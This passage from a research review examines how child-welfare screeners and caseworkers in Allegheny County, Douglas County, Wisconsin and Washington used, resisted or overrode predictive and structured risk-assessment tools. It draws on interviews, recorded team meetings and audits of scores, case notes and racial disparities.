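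The study is about developers, so it cannot show whether caseworkers would trust the algorithm, but it suggests one source of later disappointment. People in Denmark already had different uses in mind for the algorithm while it was being designed, just as each office at the Wisconsin agency had its own use for CANS. A developer may sincerely promise caseworkers a tool that only advises them, but as State A's workers found, the agency's rules determine whether it stays advisory.

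### How far prediction is to blame

The forms in England and CANS in Wisconsin did not make predictions, so prediction cannot be the whole cause of workers' distrust. In both places, as in State A, workers had to complete a form that mattered to someone else in the organization, and they found ways to comply without letting it guide them. Better statistics would not have helped much, because a worker who has already decided has no use for even a perfect forecast.

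Prediction still accounts for some of the objections. The SDM risk assessment is a statistical forecast, even though a worker rates its items by hand. State A's workers objected to the items that make it a forecast, such as the number of children and old complaints. Queensland's review recommended replacing the three tools that forecast risk, while the department kept the ones that describe a child's present safety and a family's needs. But the department also retired the two intake tools, which set criteria for handling reports rather than forecasting risk, so its choices don't show a specific objection to prediction either.

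Workers like Angela and Corey would have the same reason to object to a predictive risk model that counts a family's history. Rob would also lose his method of dealing with a score he disliked, because he would no longer enter the answers himself. He could only disagree with the score openly or go along with it.

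## Watching and recording screening teams that see one predictive score

In studies of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Douglas County, Colorado, screening staff readily disagreed with a predictive risk score. Staff resented the score much more in Allegheny County, where disagreeing with it took extra work and managers monitored how often they did so.

### How the score reaches an Allegheny screener

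The AFST applies to reports that Pennsylvania law allows the county to dismiss without an investigation. These made up 79 percent of all reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A screener takes the call, looks up the family, adds the other people connected with the child and then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

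The county calls referrals with the highest scores "mandatory" screen-ins, but a supervisor can override them by giving written reasons. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff accepted only 61 percent of these screen-ins.

The display has since changed. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), screeners now see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, they see "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen out. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. Once the county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The staff in the Allegheny research therefore decide about families they will never visit, unlike the case managers in Wisconsin.

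The first version of the AFST estimated both the chance of removal within two years and the chance that someone would report the family again, and screeners saw whichever score was highest for any child. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a methodology report, gives the example of an older child who scored 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and a younger one who scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. The county later dropped the second prediction because a family can attract many reports without serious abuse. Its current web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", which is simpler but less accurate than calling it the likelihood of removal. The difference between harm and removal had been one of the screeners' main objections.

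### What screeners knew about a family

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the county's screening office twice within two weeks, when the AFST was about five years old. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions. The screeners took 32 calls while the researchers watched, but only seven led to a recommendation made with the score. Two supervisors made another 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Because the researchers observed only 21 decisions, the study relies more on staff's own accounts than on observed behavior.

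Staff decided whether to accept a score mainly by comparing it with what they knew about the allegation. In one case the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative. The model had no data about the visit, and staff sent the case for investigation.

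Screeners also considered why someone was calling. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report can raise the score. One screener said that such a family would eventually score high enough for an investigation whatever the latest report contained. State A's workers made the same complaint about their hand-rated form, so the problem applies to any method that counts old reports. But a screener who dismisses a series of reports as a feud will sometimes be wrong, and the researchers did not follow up the children to see how often.

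Since 2018 the model has used the broad type of allegation, such as neglect or substance abuse by a caregiver, because staff asked for this. It still cannot use the details of the allegation, and a type such as "Parent/child conflict" covers both a shouting match over homework and something much worse.

### Guessing the score

The county publishes a great deal about how the AFST works, but it deliberately told its own staff little. The designers feared that screeners who knew the formula would enter whatever produced the result they wanted, as caseworkers did with CANS in Wisconsin. Few staff remembered learning which facts the model used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the researcher to explain the model.

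Screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. They would look through a family's history and, as one put it, "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's record affected the score. Screeners also discussed surprising scores with colleagues across the office, although the procedure assigns each case to one screener and one supervisor.

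Screening staff were right that earlier reports and younger children tend to raise the score. They also believed that adding people to a report raised it, which is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but adding children lowers it. Some thought that welfare payments still counted, though the county had removed those records from the model in November 2018. One screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score go up. A supervisor once saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. After such experiences, some staff considered the tool unreliable.

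Secrecy did not entirely prevent gaming either. One participant believed that the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if this might raise the score unfairly. This is much milder than changing a child's ratings to get a payment, but it shows that a worker can influence even a score computed from records. Several staff said they could use the score better if they understood it.

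### Pressure to agree

Staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but in some months staff felt they had exceeded an unspoken one. One said they sometimes went along with a score despite seeing no safety concern, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

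Overriding a score also took more work than accepting it, because staff had to explain the override in writing. The designers meant this to make staff reconsider and to let them report errors, but staff found it tedious and rarely received a useful reply. When someone did reply, they usually explained why the score had been right, and some staff stopped writing comments.

Investigators sometimes complained to supervisors about having to look into cases that seemed trivial. A supervisor who had approved an investigation because of the score could not easily explain why, since the investigator was not allowed to see the score.

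Kawakami and colleagues also saw why staff's own accounts need checking. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener saw a high score and switched from recommending a screen-out to a screen-in, saying, "I have to recommend it," even though the score was below the level for a mandatory screen-in. Without watching this happen, researchers could have concluded from an interview that the screener ignored the tool, or from a count of decisions that the screener agreed with it.

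Staff believed they disagreed with the AFST less often than they once had, partly because they were used to it and partly because they no longer expected anyone to act on their criticism. If they remembered correctly, their use of the score had moved closer to what the county wanted while they lost hope of improving it. A researcher who measured trust by how often staff agreed with the score would have concluded that trust was growing.

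Allegheny County DHS accepts that the pressure, the lack of information and the dismissive replies undermined staff's trust, but it presents these findings as mainly about perceptions and says that research on the tool's actual effects is more favorable. Screeners can dislike a tool that improves their decisions. But when a screener recommends an investigation against their own judgment because someone is counting overrides, the pressure has affected a decision about a family.

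### Risk in two years and safety tonight

Most staff said they were deciding whether a child was safe now or would be in the near future. Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old is alone every night. If the county has no earlier records on his family, his score may well be low, even though he will be alone again tonight. A 15-year-old who skips school may have a high score because the family has used many public services, though nobody suspects any danger at home.

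The county chose the longer period deliberately because its designers expected screeners to concentrate on the immediate allegation. They wanted the score to add what screeners might miss, such as a long record of minor incidents that gradually became more serious. This division of labor is reasonable, and some staff accepted it in principle but did not know how to combine the two kinds of risk in a yes-or-no decision. Others thought long-term risk should play no part in screening. Better training might help the first group, but the second disagreed with the policy itself.

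One screener said that the county's involvement makes removal more likely, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". The screener had heard the AFST described as a way to find families the agency might otherwise miss, but thought it kept pointing to families the agency already knew well.

Despite these objections, all four supervisors and some of the screeners used the score when they were unsure. One screener found it helpful with reports of a dirty house, where they worried that their own standards might affect their judgment. Another relied on it more when in a hurry. Staff generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, which were little help.

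### Twelve workers and ten redesigns

During the same visits, the researchers showed staff ideas for improving the AFST. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 12 of the same 13 people about ten ideas, seven of which had sketches. Most participants saw only some of the ideas.

All eight people who saw a version that let them add or remove information thought it would help. They wanted to leave out dead relatives and people no longer in the child's life. One supervisor asked how to account for a father who went to jail ten years ago and had since become "a productive citizen". Two screeners suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, and a supervisor proposed requiring a written reason for each change. Staff would then be making the kind of correction that Wisconsin caseworkers made to CANS in secret,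 but openly and with a record.

Six of eight people liked a list of the information the model did and did not use. They wanted details with it, since "fourth referral" could mean four separate incidents or an angry neighbor calling four times about the same one.

Opinions were more divided on showing the outcomes of similar past cases. Six of nine thought this would be at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor objected, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." This objection applies to statistical prediction in general, including the AFST score, which also depends on what happened to other families. People who feel this way will probably not trust the score more if the county explains it better.

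Staff were also wary of feedback on their own decisions. Four of six saw some value in it, but two feared managers would use it against them. A screener questioned how the county would judge a good decision, since removal is usually the harshest thing the agency does but can be right in a severe case. A supervisor suggested counting only outcomes within 90 days, because a parent might die or a family's circumstances might change in other ways no screener could foresee.

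Staff were reacting to sketches, and people often like a proposed feature they would later ignore. The interviews are more useful for showing that staff wanted to correct the score and were willing to answer for their corrections.

### Two more counties

In *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (2023), Farley, Loper and colleagues at the University of North Carolina studied two county agencies that used predictive tools in screening. They conducted 26 interviews, observed the tools in use seven times and reviewed 21 practice documents. They then checked their first findings in 11 focus groups with 39 people, including some of the tools' developers and evaluators.

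In these agencies, a supervisor opened the score during a team meeting. The team compared it with the report and the family's history, then made a decision that might or might not match the score. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the score as extra information and as a form of accountability. They also reported technical problems, poor understanding of the tool, and scores that did not match the content of the report or the legal grounds for an investigation. The journal version, *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024), adds that people's roles and the communication within an agency affected how useful they found the tools.

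The complaints largely match those in Allegheny County, so they are less likely to be peculiar to one office. The researchers do not name the two counties, but their finding that the tool was hard to use in group decisions and as part of a research study sounds much like Douglas County. If it was one of the two, this study and the Douglas County recordings are not fully independent.

### Forty-one recorded meetings in Douglas County

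Douglas County introduced its tool, the DCDA, in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The Centre explains in its methodology report that the developers considered four outcomes before choosing to predict removal from home within 24 months. The model uses 460 facts from child-welfare and public-benefits records to compute a score from 1 to 20. It does not use the parents' criminal records or anything from the current report.

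The score ranks children into twenty groups, so a score of 10 does not mean a 50 percent chance of removal. At the time of the study, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years. Those who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance, so even most of the highest-scoring children would probably not be removed in that time.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what caseworkers said about these scores. In Douglas County, groups of caseworkers called RED teams (for "read, evaluate and direct") meet to screen reports. The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, and videotaped 52 meetings. Eleven recordings were lost, and research assistants transcribed the other 41, which cover 207 reports. The paper does not give the number of reports for which a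 team saw a score.

The teams followed a set order. They read the family's earlier records, then the new report, and then discussed what to do. Teams in the score group opened the DCDA only after this discussion and were supposed to consider it in their final decision. The process took about 12 minutes per report on average, but ranged from one minute to 40.

When the score agreed with them, caseworkers said things like "sounds about right" and moved on to the next report. The researchers found no case of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's decision. A team that had already made up its mind had little reason to check whether the agreement was a coincidence or the score was right for poor reasons.

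Scores in the middle annoyed the teams. After one difficult discussion, a team opened the DCDA for guidance and got an 8, which a caseworker greeted with "eh?" Another called 12 "a very neutral number", and a third described such scores as useless. But an 8 indicated low risk, with less than a 5 percent chance that the child would be removed. The screen showed the predicted rates beside the score, yet no team discussed them. Caseworkers may have overlooked the figures, but they also had no rule about how high a risk should be before they investigated, so they could not have based the decision on a percentage even if they had understood it perfectly.

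Teams talked longest about scores that surprised them, and usually ended up finding something wrong with the score. Often they attributed the score to the family's history. One team thought a score was low because the family's past included only a drunk-driving charge, while the present trouble seemed to have started with a divorce. The team was right that the model had no information about the divorce, but the charge could not explain the score because the DCDA did not use criminal charges.

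The teams also thought that the score gave too much weight to certain facts, especially a parent's drinking. In one report the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team attributed the high score to "the alcohol". In other cases the teams knew something missing from the records. They justified four decisions to screen out reports partly by noting that a social worker was already seeing the family or that the parents were seeing a substance abuse counselor.

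Many of these explanations were sensible, but the teams used them to defend decisions they had already made. They had had three hours of training and knew little about how the model weighted facts, so they could nearly always think of a reason a score might be wrong.

The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no statistically significant link (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Here β is the change in the logarithm of the odds of an investigation for each extra point of score, so each point lowered the estimated odds by about 2 percent. The p-value of 0.72 means that if there were no real link, chance alone would often produce an estimate at least this far from zero.

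Eiermann and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scores rarely influenced decisions. The transcripts support that conclusion better than the regression does. The sample was so small that a ten-point difference in score could have doubled the odds of an investigation without the test detecting it. Also, if caseworkers and the model had both been good at identifying the same high-risk families, scores and decisions would have been correlated even if nobody had looked at the scores. The result suggests that the caseworkers and the model sorted families quite differently. The caseworkers may have been right to concentrate on the current report, or they may have missed long-term risks, but the regression cannot show which.

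### One report, from first decision to last

The researchers found only two reports in which a high score changed the outcome. One alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information. The team read the report and the records, discussed them and decided to screen the report out, but changed its decision after opening the DCDA and seeing a score of 16.

One caseworker urged the others to reconsider, saying, "The only thing that is keeping me on the fence is the lacerations." Someone answered that the cuts could have come from scratching. But the team had been told that abuse could not be ruled out, so it changed its decision.

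The score of 16 did not reflect the cuts, because the DCDA does not use the current report. It meant the family's records resembled those of other families whose children had a fairly high risk of removal, though still below 35 percent. This may have been a good reason to look again, because when an injury could equally well be an accident or abuse, the family's background is one of the few remaining pieces of evidence. But the team had read much of that background before it saw the score, so it may have counted the same facts twice.

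At least one caseworker already had doubts, and the score of 16 gave that person a reason to press them. The score did not persuade anyone who had been sure. The researchers do not report what the investigation found, so it is unclear whether the change protected a child or put a family through a needless investigation.

The other change involved an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had screened out the report because the child already had an open case, but after seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable with that decision. The team contacted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining the report with it.

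In both cases the score made the team more cautious. No team dropped an investigation because of a low score. This fits the larger trial, in which teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no more likely to screen out low-risk ones. It also fits Copeland's finding that investigators feared missing something.

But another team saw a high score of 19 on a report of suspected neglect and still screened it out. A caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school. The team seems to have been confident in its reading of the report despite the score.

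### Comparing these places with Wisconsin

Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers did not object in principle to having a DCDA score or treat it as a threat to their authority, and they opened it when they were supposed to. At the Wisconsin agency, by contrast, Saxena and Guha describe staff who had to do extra work to repair what the tools had disrupted.

| | CANS in Wisconsin | AFST in Allegheny County | DCDA in Douglas County |
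|---|---|---|---|
| Where the result comes from | The caseworker's ratings | Records, plus a few entries by the screener | Records |
| What it does | Sets foster parents' supplement | Sets a default decision at the extremes | Gives the team something to consider |
| What a worker who disagrees must do | Bargain, change the ratings or request a special rate | Get an override with written reasons, under the eye of an analytics team | Say so and move on |
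| Age of the tool when studied | Already established | About five years | Newly introduced |
| Main evidence | Interviews and observed meetings | Interviews and some observation | Recorded meetings |

The simplest explanation is that the Douglas County teams had little to resent. They had finished their usual procedure before they saw the score, no money depended on it, and they could disagree with it with almost no consequences. One team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score", but this was unusual. The lack of resistance therefore doesn't show that caseworkers trusted the DCDA, since they may just have thought it harmless.

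Staff in Allegheny County complained of pressure and extra work much as people in Wisconsin did. Allegheny's score was also a prediction from records, but no foster parent's pay depended on it. The payment rule made matters worse in Wisconsin, but a predictive model can evidently cause similar resentment and distrust without such a rule once an agency adds default decisions and monitors how often staff depart from them.

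The tool's newness is another possible explanation. Douglas County's teams had just started using the DCDA, and five years later they might have sounded like the staff in Allegheny County. Eiermann and colleagues mention that they observed the teams early. They could tell people apart within a meeting by their clothes but could not follow them from one meeting to the next, so they could not check whether anyone's opinion changed even during the study.

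The methods may also explain part of the contrast. In Allegheny County, researchers asked staff what they thought of the tool, which invites criticism. Staff in Douglas County weren't asked, so a caseworker who disliked the DCDA but wanted to get through several reports quickly might never have mentioned it.

Recordings are much the best of these methods for finding out how often something happens. They include all the moments when a team glanced at a score and moved on, which hardly anyone would remember in an interview. Interviews can give a different impression. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in the United States and Britain about three tools and classed nine of them as willing to reconsider a decision because of a tool. Two of the four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so some answers were hypothetical. The two changed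 decisions in Douglas County suggest that even people who sincerely say they would reconsider may rarely do so.

Observation covers fewer decisions than recording, but an observer can ask screeners about their decisions on the spot. That is how researchers in Allegheny County learned why a screener had given in to a score. From a recording alone, they might have thought the screener had sincerely reconsidered.

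Interviews remain the best way to learn about pressure from managers, because staff are unlikely to discuss it in front of a supervisor or a camera. The caseworkers in Douglas County knew they were being studied, and their employer made the recordings. Eiermann and colleagues think the caseworkers did not censor themselves much, since they chatted freely about their personal interests. But people can do that and still keep quiet about a tool their managers have just introduced.

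## Audits of single tools from recorded data

An audit of an agency's own records can cover thousands of screening decisions, whereas studies using observers and cameras have covered at most a few hundred. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, their 2022 audit of an older risk assessment, Saxena and colleagues concede that this kind of analysis captures only a small part of caseworkers' daily practice. They call ethnography equally important and cite the cumulative distrust found in the Wisconsin fieldwork as an example of what their own method could not find.

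### Two accounts of the same family

Saxena and colleagues audited the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a structured assessment that more than 30 states adopted, by comparing caseworkers' ratings with their case notes. During an investigation, a caseworker rates a family's risks on WARM from 0 (none) to 5 (high) and writes notes on what she saw and heard. The audit used data from an earlier project in Washington State, whose researchers had gathered the ratings and notes for about 2,000 cases and coded the notes as numbers. For abuse to a child's head, for example, they coded 1 if the notes mentioned no marks and 6 for permanent disability or death.

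They calculated one kind of mismatch like this:

mismatch rate = cases with risk in the notes but "No Risk" on WARM ÷ all cases with risk in the notes

The audit found that caseworkers had marked "No Risk" for 31.5 percent of the families whose notes described an unsafe home. The opposite mismatch is a rating of moderate risk or higher for a family whose notes indicated no risk.

| Item | Risk in notes, "No Risk" on WARM | No risk in notes, moderate or higher on WARM |
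|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognize the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child can't protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The paper calls these mismatches "false negatives" and "false positives", terms that normally imply that one of the two sources is right. Saxena and colleagues warn against reading them as error rates for WARM, because the same caseworker produced both accounts and both can be true. A caseworker may rate a child's risk as high because of sexual abuse, and then write that the child is no longer in danger because the mother has acted to protect her. The caseworker may also have written the notes on a different day, when the situation had changed or her memory of it had faded. The 45 percent may have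 arisen because caseworkers rated nearly every toddler as unable to protect himself, but mentioned it in the notes only if no reliable adult was around.

The rates could understate the disagreement, because a caseworker who wrote about serious danger but marked "low" instead of "No Risk" does not count as a mismatch. Some rates may also be based on very few families. For example, the paper gives a rate of 25 percent for medical evidence of sexual abuse but not the number of cases, so the rate could reflect one case out of four.

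Many agencies hold back from using predictive models because they worry that their data isn't clean enough, StateScoop reported in December 2025. The WARM audit suggests that cleaning the data would not solve every problem. A developer who trains a model on the ratings alone gets a different picture of many families from the one in the notes, even if nobody made a mistake in either.

### The caseworker's opinion inside the score

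Saxena and colleagues also used logistic regression to examine which WARM items predicted a high overall risk rating. One of the strongest predictors was "cooperation with agency". Each additional point of risk on that item multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 1.52 (the odds ratio) when the other items stayed the same. If a family's chance of such a rating was 50 percent, one more point for poor cooperation would raise it to about 60 percent. The odds ratio for how often abuse or neglect had occurred was only 1.24.

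The outcome here is the caseworker's own rating of the family's overall risk, not what later happened to the child. A caseworker who had trouble getting a mother to return calls tended to rate her as a greater risk. The caseworker probably also rated her as a worse parent, since poor cooperation was strongly correlated with low ratings for parenting skills, nurturance and protection of the child. Saxena and colleagues see this as a way for bias to enter a score that looks objective. Parents have no say in the cooperation rating, and how well they cooperate depends partly on how well the caseworker listens and earns their trust.

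This is a fair concern, but the audit can't show that the caseworkers were wrong, because nobody checked the ratings against later harm. A father who refuses to let anyone see his child may well be more dangerous than one who allows it. The individual odds ratios also need careful interpretation. In the same model, a higher risk rating for the main caregiver on an item called "deviant arousal" almost halved the odds of a high overall rating, which makes no sense as a description of how anyone judges risk. Models with many overlapping items often produce odd results like this.

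If the pattern is real, a tool is harder to separate from a caseworker's judgment than is commonly assumed. Investigators in other states complained that their forms' scores overrode what they knew about a family, but much of the Washington form recorded the caseworker's own opinion of the family as points.

### Predicting which children go home

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested whether ratings or notes better predicted how a case would end. Their data came from a team that helps parents get their children back, at a Midwestern agency, probably the one in the Wisconsin ethnography. The team used two assessments at the start and end of its work with each family. Parents rate their own attitudes to raising children on the Adult Adolescent Parenting Inventory (AAPI), and a caseworker rates the family's home, safety and relationships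 on the North Carolina Family Assessment Scale (NCFAS).

The researchers had notes and outcomes for 277 families, but they had both AAPI and NCFAS scores for only 133 of them. They trained 14 statistical models to predict whether a child would return to the parents. Some models used the scores, some used the notes, and some used both. A program converted each family's notes into 19 numbers, each measuring how much of the text dealt with a particular topic.

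The best models that used only ratings were right 86.4 percent of the time. More than 80 percent of the children went home, so a model could do about as well by predicting a return for every child, and several models did this. The best ratings-only model identified 16.7 percent of the children who did not go home, and the best notes-only model identified 35.7 percent. Adding ratings to the notes made the models worse at identifying these children.

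Moon and colleagues conclude that the ratings are largely irrelevant to how children leave care, and they argue for moving away from predictive algorithms in child welfare. Their samples are too small to support this. The published rates imply that the researchers tested the AAPI model on only six children who did not go home and the notes model on 14. The AAPI model identified one of the six, so one more correct prediction would have doubled its percentage. The notes model identified five of the 14.

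The researchers also point out that guessing at random with even odds would have identified 50 percent of these children, but would also have wrongly flagged half of the children who did go home. The AAPI model wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of the children who went home. Moon and colleagues used the same fixed cut-off for every model because they thought comparing performance across cut-offs would hide the kinds of error each model made. A lower threshold for predicting that a child would not return might or might not have made the ratings look more useful.

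The outcome measure was also imprecise. The researchers counted a child as not returned if caseworkers were still trying to reunite the family while preparing a second plan, although some of those children may have gone home later. Caseworkers also gave the ratings to the court as part of their evidence. A mother who wants her son back has reason to give reassuring answers about her attitudes, and a caseworker who wants to recommend his return has reason to rate the home favorably. Moon and colleagues suspect that such motives affected the ratings. If so, the ratings at the end of a case would be similar whatever the judge decided, which would be a milder form of what happened to CANS.

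### Work that no form records

Case notes may be more useful for learning what caseworkers do all day. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, analyzed 9,719 notes on 310 families at the agency studied in the ethnography. They used topic modeling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One group contained "visit", "canceled", "conflict" and "voicemail". Three of the researchers then read the notes that best matched each group, labeled the group, and asked caseworkers whether the label was right.

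The final 17 topics include much work that isn't reflected in any score. Caseworkers drove children to see their parents and wrote down whether they cried on the way. They left repeated messages for a mother who did not answer, got birth parents and foster parents to agree on medical consent, and went to court with families who found the process confusing. During the pandemic, they taught parents to use video calls. Agency staff said that caseworkers spent about half their time on documentation.

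The researchers say that the earlier ethnography at the same agency had not found these patterns. Saxena had observed team meetings and interviewed mostly supervisors and consultants, so the ethnography could easily have missed caseworkers' direct work with children. The patterns also help to explain why staff resented extra forms. A caseworker who has spent the afternoon driving three children across the city may still have a CANS assessment due the next morning, and the assessment will not take the driving into account.

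In the same study, the researchers tried to measure power from grammar. Their program gave a person points for being the subject of a forceful verb, so a mother who "refused" to speak to a caseworker scored high and the caseworker scored low. On this basis the researchers question the common belief that caseworkers hold the most power. But the method measures who resists whom in a sentence, which is very different from who decides where a child lives. A mother who refuses to talk does not control what happens next. On WARM, a caseworker could have rated the same refusal as poor cooperation, which could have counted as a reason to consider her children at risk.

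In a follow-up, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) argue that the child-protection system is itself a source of risk for families, because caseworkers watch parents closely and parents have little say in decisions. They also found that a family's risks and strengths shifted throughout a case, so a score from a single day cannot give a complete picture. The researchers supplied "anchor words" to steer the program that analyzed the casenotes toward themes from existing theory, so the themes it found are partly the ones they were looking for. The shifts over time, however, would be expected even without the program's analysis.

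The researchers warn against feeding case notes into predictive models. The notes give the caseworker's view of a family, not the family's own, so a model trained on them would learn the caseworker's prejudices along with her knowledge. Case notes remain hard to interpret even with newer language models. In undated slides on more recent research, Guha, who worked on all of these case-note and WARM studies, reports that such models had difficulty identifying which notes were relevant to a family's service plan as cases grew more complex. In very long cases, caseworkers were dealing with new problems that the plan did not mention.

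### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

The best-known audits of a predictive risk model are of the AFST in Allegheny County. They mostly cover its first version, which the county replaced in November 2018, so they do not describe the present tool.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares screening staff's decisions on reports from August 2016 to May 2018 with the decisions the county would have made using the score alone. Under this hypothetical rule, the county would have investigated every report that scored 15 or higher and no others. The county never used such a rule, but some critics fear that an agency short of money might.

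Just before the paper was presented at a conference, the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analyses. In the researchers' data, for example, one child could appear under several identification numbers. The county supplied a new dataset, and two days later Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) released *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* with every calculation redone.

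| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone: Black and white children screened in | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the score: Black and white children screened in | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| "Accurate" decisions, score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| "Accurate" decisions, staff with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

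The racial gap under staff decisions was less than half the gap under the score alone in both versions. The accuracy comparison reversed between versions, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about whether the score or the staff were more accurate. They had counted a decision to investigate as accurate if officials removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. That standard is doubtful anyway, because nobody knows what would have happened to a child if the staff had decided the other way.

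The correction also weakened one reason for using 15 as the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because about as many children would then be investigated under the rule as under the staff's decisions. In the corrected data, 58 percent of all children would have been investigated under the rule, well above the staff's rate for either race, so some of the larger racial gap could come from investigating more families in general. The higher rate of investigation does not explain the whole gap, because Black children were 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated under the rule, compared with 16 percent under the staff's decisions. In the original data, staff also had the smaller gap at every cut-off from 10 upward.

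Staff disagreed with the score in both directions and for both races, so they did not achieve this simply by screening out Black families. In the original data, they screened out 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children against the rule. They also screened in 13.1 percent of Black children whom the rule would have screened out. The paper's text gives 29.5 percent for white children, but its screening rates imply about 19 percent.

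The researchers looked for reasons during the same 2021 office visits in which they watched staff use the AFST. Nine of the 13 people thought the score was too high for families with a long history of using public services and too low for families without one. Black families in the county tend to have more of this history, so adjusting for it would narrow the racial gap even if a screener never thought about race. Seven people said they did not base decisions on race, while five screeners said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. One of these five, who was handling the case of a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals, said the boy's dentist had not reported the family for five years "because he's white".

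These explanations are plausible, but staff gave them at least three years after the decisions, when the county was using a newer version of the score, and after the researchers had shown them similar figures on racial gaps. Before the county adopted the AFST, the gap under staff decisions was 7.8 points in the corrected data, so staff may have kept deciding much as they had before. The reduction claimed in the paper's title is relative to a hypothetical policy. *Better Together?* (2025) reports newer estimates of racial disparities from a field experiment that randomized whether staff had access to a tool for each family.

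A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If children in one group face more danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they cannot tell from their data which differences are justified.

### When the score was wrong

For more than two years, the county's software miscalculated some AFST scores because certain database queries returned zero instead of the correct value, such as the number of earlier reports on a family. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still look up the correct records themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this accident, which no agency could ethically have arranged as an experiment, to examine whether staff followed incorrect scores.

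Researchers analyzed 11,802 referrals, comparing the score that staff had seen with one the county recalculated later. Most of the errors were small. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When investigators visited the families whose score had been too low, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

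Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They clearly adjusted for these errors only at the top of the scale, where they investigated 57 percent of the referrals that the software had marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all referrals it had marked as mandatory. This fits the fear of missing an endangered child that Copeland's investigators described.

The result is good evidence that staff didn't follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they detected errors. A screener who read the family's records and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern, because the records showed the history that the faulty score had left out. De-Arteaga and colleagues answer that staff changed which families they investigated once they had the tool, so they were not ignoring it altogether. Some may have used it only when the records left them in doubt.

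The recalculated scores could also include details that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If an investigation added information that raised the score, investigated families would seem to have been scored too low originally. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros. They are probably right, but the changes may still exaggerate the pattern somewhat.

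They also caution that following a score is different from trusting it. A screener may believe that a family's long-term risk is high and still decide against an investigation because a colleague visited last week. Staff in Allegheny County had worked for a long time with scores that were wrong, so some of the distrust that researchers heard about there in 2021 may have been justified, even though staff could not have known about the errors.

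### Experienced and newer screeners

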